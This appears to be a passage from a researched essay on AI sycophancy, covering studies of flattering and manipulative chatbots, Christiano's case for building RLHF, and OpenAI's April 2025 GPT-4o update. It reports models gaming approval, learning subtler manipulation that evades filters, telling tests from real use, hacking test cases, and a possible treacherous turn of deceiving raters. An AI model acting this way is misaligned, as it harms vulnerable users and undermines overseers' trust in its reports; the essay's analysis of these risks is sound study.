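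Such a model is hard to catch. If 2% of conversations involve a vulnerable user, a random check of 50 conversations has about a 36% chance of including none of them. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training improved test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but in some cases the chatbot then learned subtler manipulation. This resembles, on a small scale, Cotra's fear that penalties might teach a model to hide its bad behaviour.

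The users were simulated, and the vulnerable ones were easy to spot because their background descriptions implied they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues claimed only that these users' ratings were plausible for a minority of real people, not that they were typical. The experiment shows what a model can learn in training when such users exist, but not how many there are.

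### What flattery does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon tested how flattery affects people. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues used three sets of prompts. On 3,027 requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked only posts in which readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so the human figure is 0%, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The third set was 6,560 statements about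 harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

These percentages leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. The typical model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. A model that usually stays neutral could therefore still score high.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them wrong, and read an AI reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table compares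 people who got the sycophantic version with those who got the critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed author | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

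The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, but it still appeared after one conversation. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI changed the results. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

People also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. This directly supports the warning about approval, because a company that trained on such ratings, or chose between models by return visits, would be selecting for replies that made people less willing to apologise.

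The experiments had no neutral group, because participants tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. The evidence for dependence is also limited, since Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would come back but did not check whether they did.

### How much of it comes from approval

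If untrained models already agree with users, training on approval can't be the whole cause. Yao and colleagues looked for the origin of this agreement in 13 versions of small open models, from the untrained "base" model to the finished product. Earlier studies had mostly counted how often a model changed its answer, which depends on both its starting odds and how far the user shifts them. Suppose one model favours the right answer by 3 to 1 and another by 30 to 1, and a user's wrong suggestion divides both odds by five. The first model switches and the second doesn't, although the suggestion had the same effect on each. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the starting odds and the shift separately.

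The tests found two habits with different origins. Every base model gave weight to a claim in the question, and more weight if a professor made it than if an unreliable person did. Human writing is full of such deference, so a model could easily pick it up by learning to predict text. Later training made models more likely to give way in conversation. When the user objected to an answer without offering a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept to it, but every version with further training dropped right answers more often than its base model did. Some of those versions had learned only from example answers and not yet from preferences, so training on approval isn't the only way models learn to give in.

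In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined human preference data. They worked at Meta, which trains models on such data. They argued that agreement is sycophantic only when the user's claim doesn't deserve it, and used a language model to grade answers in three public preference datasets, including the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had studied.

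| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and note that it was often strongest where the user was right. They conclude that the data weaken the simple story that people teach models to flatter. That describes the raters fairly, but a weak preference can still have a strong effect. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections. That is close to the 60% in the earlier worked example, where hard training turned the preference into nearly a rule.

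Who does the rating also matters. When users made unsound claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, which uses paid annotators from five countries, it lost slightly more often than it won. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

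Models can also be pushed towards agreement without human approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge, and inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge's instructions stressed values such as empathy than when they played those values down. Without any training, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models.

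### Who decides what is sycophantic

Most of these studies used a language model or a fixed rule to decide which answers were sycophantic. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed the methods and found that none of the studies had measured how people perceive the behaviour. A model that changes its answer after "Are you sure?" may be unstable rather than sycophantic. They suggested that researchers who don't ask people should use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

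The criticism is right about the word, and it matters most for advice and opinions, which often have no agreed correct answer. It applies less to the tests with false facts, because a model that drops a correct answer under pressure has made a mistake, whatever people call it. Researchers have also begun to study how users evaluate sycophantic AI in everyday tasks, for example in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026). But users may not be good judges of sycophancy. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

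### Scores in late 2026

Recent models still flatter users, though developers can reduce this. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models that September, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, in 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 that called for some warmth. The models were often sycophantic and rarely cold. Of the failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a test that stops there would miss most of them. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in every model, but it also made the models colder towards people who deserved support. About half of these new failures were severe.

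Anthropic found a milder form of the same trade-off. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a public report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6, but that discouraging or moralising replies had become slightly more common. It also reported that the model seems largely able to tell tests from real use. Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour, but this ability makes any good score harder to trust, for the reason Cotra gave.

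### Which predictions held

The robot hand's lesson, that models trained on approval learn to exploit what raters can't see, has held up best. The booking chatbot did this with words. Over-optimisation is equally well established, both in OpenAI's experiments and in Meta's chatbots. Tests also bear out the prediction that people would reward flattery, though raters reward it less than users do when judging their own affairs.

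Training on approval only partly explains sycophancy. Models pick up some deference from human text, and training on example answers seems to add more. Training on approval then strengthens some kinds of deference and fails to remove others. The evidence on user dependence is even weaker, because none of these studies followed users long enough to see it develop.

None of these experiments tested for schemers. Williams and colleagues came closest, but their chatbot was pursuing the reward it was trained on, not hiding another goal. Sycophancy scores can't show whether a model is a schemer either, because a schemer could do well on them. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. That estimate is about dangerous behaviour in general, and it leaves open whether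 training on approval would produce the kind of model Cotra described.

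## Why the inventors of training on human feedback went ahead

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper that brought RLHF to modern neural networks, expected serious trouble with the method before he built it. About two months after ChatGPT came out, he published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), in which he explained why he had gone ahead. He still stood behind the work, which he did at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020.

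### What Christiano expected to go wrong

Since 2015 Christiano had thought that the simplest plausible way to make AI do what people want was to train it on people's judgements of its actions and their likely consequences. He also expected simple versions of this to run into difficulties and thought they might not work at all.

One difficulty was that consequences are hard to judge, so people may approve of a result that only looks right. In a small example, a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object.

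Christiano also worried about losing control of AI. A model might behave well only until it no longer had to, then act against people too quickly for them to stop it. Researchers call this a "treacherous turn", and he thought it would be hard to estimate the chance of one during training. He later connected the two worries in an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast (2023). A model trained to earn high ratings in many situations might learn to pursue the rating itself, and take control of the rating process by deceiving or intimidating the raters.

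He didn't know whether these flaws would become fatal before or after AI was powerful enough to transform society, including research on AI safety. If they became fatal only afterwards, RLHF might work long enough to help researchers find something better. He agreed that the whole approach being impractical would be a powerful argument against his work. But he thought the existing arguments showed only that deceptive AI was plausible, and could not justify being 90% confident in it rather than 50%.

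Christiano wrote this after RLHF had become a success, so hindsight could have influenced his account of his motives. But he and his colleagues had already reported the robot hand's failure in 2017.

### A step towards harder methods

Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what would go wrong if it worked. He built RLHF partly to get them working on fixes. One proposed fix is Christiano's iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of a model, and the next model learns from the result. Another is debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge. Both need a way to train a model on human judgements, which RLHF provides.

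Paul Christiano planned to have RLHF working on language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year. Both took about two and a half times as long as he expected. Geoffrey Irving, who favoured debate, led the team that finished the first language project in 2019. Christiano then took over and improved the method until it seemed ready to use in products, and some of the team later built InstructGPT.

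Christiano also thought researchers would learn more about the risks by building systems than by arguing about them. He expected few people to care about speculative failures of RLHF if nobody had built it, especially while ordinary models were misbehaving in more obvious ways. Building it would also teach safety researchers how to turn ideas into working systems.

Ajeya Cotra, who used sycophants and schemers to illustrate the method's dangers, said many safety researchers, including Christiano, agreed that human feedback alone would probably lead to an AI takeover. She gave three reasons why safety researchers had worked on it. Like Christiano, she thought that methods such as debate needed human feedback to work well first. Human feedback also gave researchers a realistic baseline for judging whether a cleverer method was any better. Finally, she thought it was better than fully automated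 rewards, such as points for winning games or proving theorems, because with those, developers would have to wait for a model to become smart enough to be helpful. Cotra did not think safety researchers should spend much more time refining plain human feedback.

Human feedback did not replace automated rewards for long. Developers have since expanded reinforcement learning on tasks that software can score, such as writing code that passes tests. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, recalled that Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases" and that OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot". This supports Cotra's view that automated rewards have their own dangers, but human feedback only postponed those dangers.

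Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. He told TIME (2023) that he mainly wanted to return to theory, and that several collaborators were leaving to found Anthropic. He also thought AI companies would need pressure from people not seen as their partisans. In *What just happened?* (2026), a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 found no public criticism that Christiano had made of the company while he worked there. The researcher argued that Christiano's reputation had made OpenAI's strategy look sounder.

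### How much sooner powerful AI might arrive

In a footnote he added later, Christiano offered a "wild" guess about the downside of his work on RLHF and early language models. He thought it put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but outside the top ten. He guessed that it had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer (0.3% of four years is about four days).

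Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had done as much to advance AI as about $10 billion of investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

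Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users and made it easy to try, at a time when most people had not noticed how good language models were. He thought ChatGPT would have made much the same impression if it had learned by imitating good conversations. As evidence, he said that text-davinci-003, which used RLHF, differed only modestly from text-davinci-002, an earlier OpenAI model trained on examples.

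But that comparison is weak evidence of what ChatGPT would have been like without human ratings. Another commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 had learned from the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Both models therefore learned from approval, and a company that used only the simpler method would still have rewarded whatever its reviewers liked.

Habryka found new evidence a few weeks later in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which was hostile to some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka thought it was too erratic to make money. Another commenter blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. A third suggested that RLHF does little to improve good answers but more to prevent bad ones. If so, RLHF could matter greatly to a company deciding whether to release a chatbot,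 even if it hardly changed the average answer.

The retrospective *What just happened?* cites another result that supports Habryka. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The retrospective describes the larger model as already trained on good examples, but in the sentence it quotes, OpenAI calls the model only GPT-3. If the larger model had no such training, the result does not isolate the effect of RLHF, because the small model learned from examples as well as ratings.

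The two men disagreed less about money than it first seemed. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2–5% of that. Habryka thought this money did three to five times as much to speed up powerful AI as other AI spending, because more of it went directly to that goal. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse.

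| Who estimated | Cause | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. All these figures are guesses, and Christiano's lowest covers only his own contribution. Both men were also concerned that ChatGPT drew more people and companies into the field, an effect the table leaves out.

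### Whether others would have built it

Christiano thought someone would certainly have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially. He gave the example of John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. He expected Schulman would have found this method or one just as good.

Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if Christiano had warned him that RLHF would make chatbots easier to sell. Christiano doubted this, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. According to *What just happened?*, ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, Schulman's project to let a model search the web. Schulman had presented WebGPT as safety work, arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. The retrospective adds that the people most likely to have built a ChatGPT-like product first were also safety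 researchers, and that they too told themselves someone else would do it. That excuse is weaker for them than for rivals with no shared concern, because they might have been able to agree to wait.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture challenged the argument more broadly. It pointed out that few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT and they faced little market pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them could go unused for years. It also warned that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own. If 100 people each brought powerful AI four days closer, and these effects were additive, it would arrive more than a year sooner.

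Conjecture also argued that small early advances matter more because progress is exponential, but this assumes that early advances also speed up later progress. Suppose AI's abilities double every year on some scale. A discovery that raises them by 1% brings any later milestone forward by about five days, whether the milestone is two years away or ten, even though the gap in ability widens over time. If the discovery instead makes the growth itself 1% faster, a milestone ten years away arrives about 36 days sooner. Early progress therefore does much more harm if it attracts money and people that speed up later work, as Habryka believed ChatGPT had.

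### Whether waiting would only have postponed progress

Christiano's remaining defence was that avoiding RLHF would create an "overhang". People would underestimate AI for longer, then invest suddenly when they discovered what it could do. He would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because cheap early systems would leave more room for a sudden jump. He also expected most useful safety research to happen once AI was close to being dangerous, so he put less value on time gained earlier.

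Conjecture replied that uncovering a model's hidden abilities itself advances AI. A small group of people around the game AI Dungeon knew for a few years that models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step. The trick's slow spread delayed progress, since models' abilities rose significantly once it became widely known and companies trained models to use it.

In the podcast interview, Christiano guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, faster progress later would cancel half to two-thirds of the delay, leaving four to six months. By the time of the interview, he thought a pause would be good because governments had begun to prepare. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done some harm by speeding up AI, though much less than a general acceleration would. But he still believed that work on alignment, meaning getting AI to act as people intend, reduced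 the risk of an AI takeover enough to justify the speed it added.

Early work on RLHF did not prevent a rapid rise in AI spending. *What just happened?* cites estimates that AI investment accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now spend more on equipment and buildings than the world invests in oil and gas production. Christiano could reply that spending would have risen even more suddenly without that work, but nobody can test this.

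### How RLHF encouraged larger models

Christiano thought the case against safety researchers working on training language models was stronger than the case against RLHF. But the two were hard to separate at OpenAI. Amodei, who describes himself as a co-inventor of RLHF, led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, he said the whole reason for making the models larger was that they "weren't smart enough" for RLHF.

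Another founder added that the safety team had also worked on scaling to forecast AI's progress, so that others would take safety seriously. *What just happened?* quotes a similar recollection from Irving, whose team had struggled to get models to follow instructions and decided to make them stronger. It reports that Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI.

Amodei told Fortune (2023) that he and the colleagues who left with him to found Anthropic believed models would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give the models values. On that view, larger models made safety training more urgent. But OpenAI had also wanted to build larger models partly so that it could do safety training, and Christiano's estimate of a few days leaves out some of what his colleagues did for that reason.

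### What RLHF led to

Christiano had expected harder methods such as debate to start working on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. He called this delay the most compelling argument that his work had made little difference, because researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and studied something else in the meantime.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) set out OpenAI's plans to perfect RLHF, use AI to help people evaluate answers, and eventually automate alignment research. Anthropic had meanwhile developed constitutional AI, in which a model compares its own behaviour with written principles and learns from the comparison. This reduces the need for human raters but uses much of the same training machinery, as Christiano had predicted later methods would.

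Leike still credits RLHF with much of the field's progress. In a May 2026 post, reproduced as *The Evolution of AI Alignment Research Over a Decade*, he wrote that applying it to language models had made alignment work "a lot more practical". In *Alignment is not solved*, he reported that simple changes to training had cut one kind of harmful behaviour by AI agents to almost zero in Anthropic's tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. He measured progress mainly with AI auditors, which he called very imperfect.

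Leike was less positive about the difficulty Christiano had started with. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to supervise models on hard tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress. Leike thought alignment was still in "easy mode" because people could read and understand what models produced, and he called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

Anthropic has since used AI to do some of this research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to use language models to study how people could supervise AI smarter than themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten failures, including sycophancy, in small open models. It chose failures that researchers could score with objective tests. When people have to judge the work themselves, they could miss an automated researcher's mistakes.

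## Warnings about chatbots, from Replika in 2020 to the GPT-4o update of 2025

In 2020, while Christiano's team at OpenAI was refining RLHF, colleagues in policy and safety research were arguing about people who had become attached to a chatbot. Over the next five years, employees at OpenAI and Google warned that people could become dependent on chatbots. In April 2025, an OpenAI team objected to a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, but the company released it because people who tried it liked it.

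### Replika and the adults who chose it

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI already sold outside developers access to its language model. One customer was Replika, whose app let people create an AI friend. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, said that many users fell in love with theirs and that sexual exchanges were common.

The fullest account of what followed is *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Use of Replika boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers studied the app more closely. Steven Adler, one of those researchers, recalled that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and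 suicidal tendencies.

Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, was alarmed that vulnerable people were trusting OpenAI's model, which nobody had trained to give therapy. When she asked it about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes replied with detailed and disturbing guidance.

Employees then debated AI companionship and emotional manipulation in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some others thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while their opponents argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. This argument has some force, because Replika's users knew they were choosing a companion app, and their distress at losing it could mean that it had been helping them. But the argument is weaker for people who can't easily judge what they are choosing, such as someone in crisis who gets dangerous advice from a sympathetic companion.

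Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for "adult content". This rule did not address much of Krueger's concern, since a chatbot can encourage dependence or give harmful advice about food without sexual content.

Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back had presented risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her tests and the memos date from the time, so they are good evidence that OpenAI's staff foresaw harm to vulnerable users. The evidence that she foresaw what training on human approval would do is weaker, because she linked the training to these risks in an interview years later.

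Staff returned to the subject in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, made threats and told a Times columnist that it loved him. This time they discussed how "misaligned" models, whose aims differ from those of their makers, might manipulate people. This concern is closer to the fear of losing control of AI than to the worry about training on human approval.

### Google's unreleased chatbot and the 2022 slides

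Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built an early chatbot at Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, but Google refused to release it because of safety concerns. According to Harrison Dupré's *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User*, they considered the refusal bureaucratic and left to found Character.AI in 2021. Their service opened to the public in 2022 and let people talk to chatbots that played celebrities, fictional characters and invented companions.

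Unlike the demanding members Hirschman had in mind, these two engineers left because they thought Google was too cautious. Google's refusal kept a companion chatbot out of its own products for a while, but the public still got one.

In December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's AI safety experts warned the company's executives in a slide presentation that people could become too emotionally attached to chatbots. They said users who took life advice from AI might suffer "diminished health and well-being" and a "loss of agency", and that some who grew very dependent might come to think the technology was sentient. Grant (2023) described the slides in the Times the following August, in *Google tests an AI assistant that offers life advice*.

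Google at first acted in line with the warning. When it launched its chatbot in March 2023, it barred the chatbot, Bard, from giving medical, financial or legal advice. But by August its merged lab, Google DeepMind, was testing tools for at least 21 kinds of task, including life advice. A contractor, Scale AI, had assembled more than 100 experts with doctorates, and even more other workers, to test them. In one sample request, the user could not afford to attend a close friend's wedding and did not know how to tell her.

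A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that many such evaluations were always under way and that isolated samples did not represent the company's plans. This is a reasonable answer, since a careful company should test a risky use before deciding on it. But the method could not detect the harm the safety experts had described, because a worker who can judge whether a reply about a wedding is kind and sensible can't tell whether someone who asks for such replies every week is gradually losing the habit of deciding things alone.

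Twenty current and former Google researchers warned in an April 2024 paper on persuasive AI that chatbots posed a particularly high risk when they built trust through flattery or simulated empathy, that children were easier to manipulate than adults, and that a user could be "persuaded to take their own life". Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in an intense relationship with a Character.AI character, had died by suicide two months earlier, but his family had not yet sued.

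About four months after the paper, Google paid Character.AI $2.7 billion for a licence and rehired Shazeer, De Freitas and 30 of their staff. Shazeer went on to co-lead Gemini, Google's main family of language models. When Harrison Dupré asked whether Google's leaders had known of the paper before the deal, a spokesperson declined to answer. In a statement, Google described itself and Character.AI as "completely separate, unrelated companies" and denied having any role in designing Character.AI's models.

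### OpenAI and MIT study heavy users

OpenAI did not study its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until it built a new voice mode in 2024. The voice sighed, paused for breath, and sounded so flirtatious during a live demonstration that OpenAI cut the sound. Outside testers thanked the chatbot more often than usual and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers then joined the MIT Media Lab to study how such conversations affected people.

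One half of the work covered ordinary use. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, had a language model label more than 3 million conversations so that no person had to read them. The labels recorded, for instance, whether a user sought support and whether the chatbot used a pet name. The researchers also collected 4,076 survey responses in November 2024, 2,333 from randomly chosen users of the voice mode and 1,743 from "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 people sending the most messages in that mode.

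Most people used ChatGPT in a neutral or practical way, and a small number had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Power users were slightly more likely than other users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. The survey was voluntary, so it may have missed people who were least attached or who did not want to admit how attached they were.

The other half was an experiment, reported by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a professional-sounding voice, or a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal, or anything the person liked). They measured loneliness, contact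 with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher for dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. For the same amount of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages faded among heavier users. The results are therefore more mixed than Hill and Valentino-DeVries suggest when they write that voice made no difference.

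The researchers assigned the version and the topic at random, but people decided how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people whose lives were getting worse that month may have turned to the chatbot more. Loneliness fell slightly on average, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain the drop. Dependence was generally low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

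People randomly assigned to use text averaged 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the professional voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. Talking may take longer than typing, but that cannot explain the gap of about 11% between the two voices. A company that judged the versions by time spent would choose the engaging voice. It would also count the heaviest users as its greatest successes, although they had the worst outcomes in the study.

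Fang and colleagues dated their paper 25 March 2025. One month later, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that it had chosen partly because people came back to that version more often.

### How OpenAI built and released the April update

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, according to Nick Turley, who had joined the company in 2022 after working at Dropbox and Instacart. Some researchers asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, when Turley was in charge of an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure.

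Signs of trouble had already appeared in March, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said the emails had alerted the company to behaviour it had not seen before.

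For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe, to try to improve the model's skill at science and coding, its intuition and its memory of past conversations. They also added the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had trained the model on its users' preferences before. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used their choices to train updates to GPT-4o.

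OpenAI later explained that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores an accurate answer at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.4, while the thumbs-up signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. The accurate answer scores higher, by 0.58 to 0.50, if the thumbs-up signal makes up a fifth of the total reward, but the flattering answer scores higher once that share exceeds one third, and at one half it leads by 0.65 to 0.55.

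Training then widens the difference, as in the earlier example of the raters. If β is 0.1 and the model starts out giving each answer half the time, raising the share of thumbs-ups from a fifth to a half increases flattering answers from 31% to 73%. Engineers who tested a small increase in that share might see little wrong, but combining it with other changes could then make flattering answers the majority.

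OpenAI then narrowed the versions to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The safety tests that could stop a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with questions about suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had been researching emotional reliance but had not yet made this work part of its release process.

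Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) adds that ten days before the release, OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from its framework for assessing risks before launching a model. It also notes that the Financial Times had reported a substantial cut in the time and resources for safety testing. Neither change explains the flattery, and OpenAI's account suggests that more time would not have helped much unless someone had used it to test for sycophancy.

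OpenAI gave the remaining versions to a small share of users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known inside OpenAI as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day.

HH still had to pass what OpenAI called a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Managers gave more weight to the favourable test results. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Altman announced that the update had improved both "intelligence and personality".

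Users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other examples were more worrying. When someone claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT praised them for speaking the truth so clearly.

OpenAI watched the reactions for two days. Late on Sunday, to reduce the flattery quickly, it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Meanwhile, the ChatGPT teams met in a "war room" in San Francisco to find the cause. They concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

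OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the flattery to a focus on short-term feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and the company's longer account suggested that the memory feature could make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up ratings. In July, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes.

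### Two accounts of the warning

OpenAI published its detailed account on 2 May, a week after the release, and the employees' version appeared that November. The two accounts differ on whether anyone recognised the problem in time.

| | OpenAI's account | Employees' account |
|---|---|---|
| What testers noticed | The model "felt" slightly off, and some testers were more concerned about its tone and style | The model was too eager to continue conversations and to validate users |
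| Whether they named sycophancy | Testers did not explicitly flag it, though staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" | The Model Behavior team opened a Slack channel to discuss it |
| Why OpenAI released it | Good test scores and positive signals from users | Performance metrics outweighed the team's judgement |

Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI's denial covers only what testers flagged "as part of our internal hands-on testing", and a tester might report a problem of tone in a formal review but call it sycophancy on Slack. Still, most readers of OpenAI's account would conclude that nobody had quite identified the problem before the launch. The channel's existence is fairly credible because three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about it, although the reporters did not publish its messages or say which managers read them.

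Either the managers who approved HH knew about the channel and overrode a specific warning, or they didn't know about it and the team most likely to notice flattery had no reliable way to tell them what it had found. In either case, OpenAI admits the more damaging point, that it weighed its testers' "subjective flags" against the A/B test and that releasing the model was "the wrong call".

A flattering model would probably do well in a test of what users liked, so the A/B test could not resolve the team's objection, just as MSI could not settle the dispute at Facebook.

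### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would take its testers' judgement more seriously. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That measure may correct for flattery that people soon tire of, but it is still an approval signal, and a person who has become dependent on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

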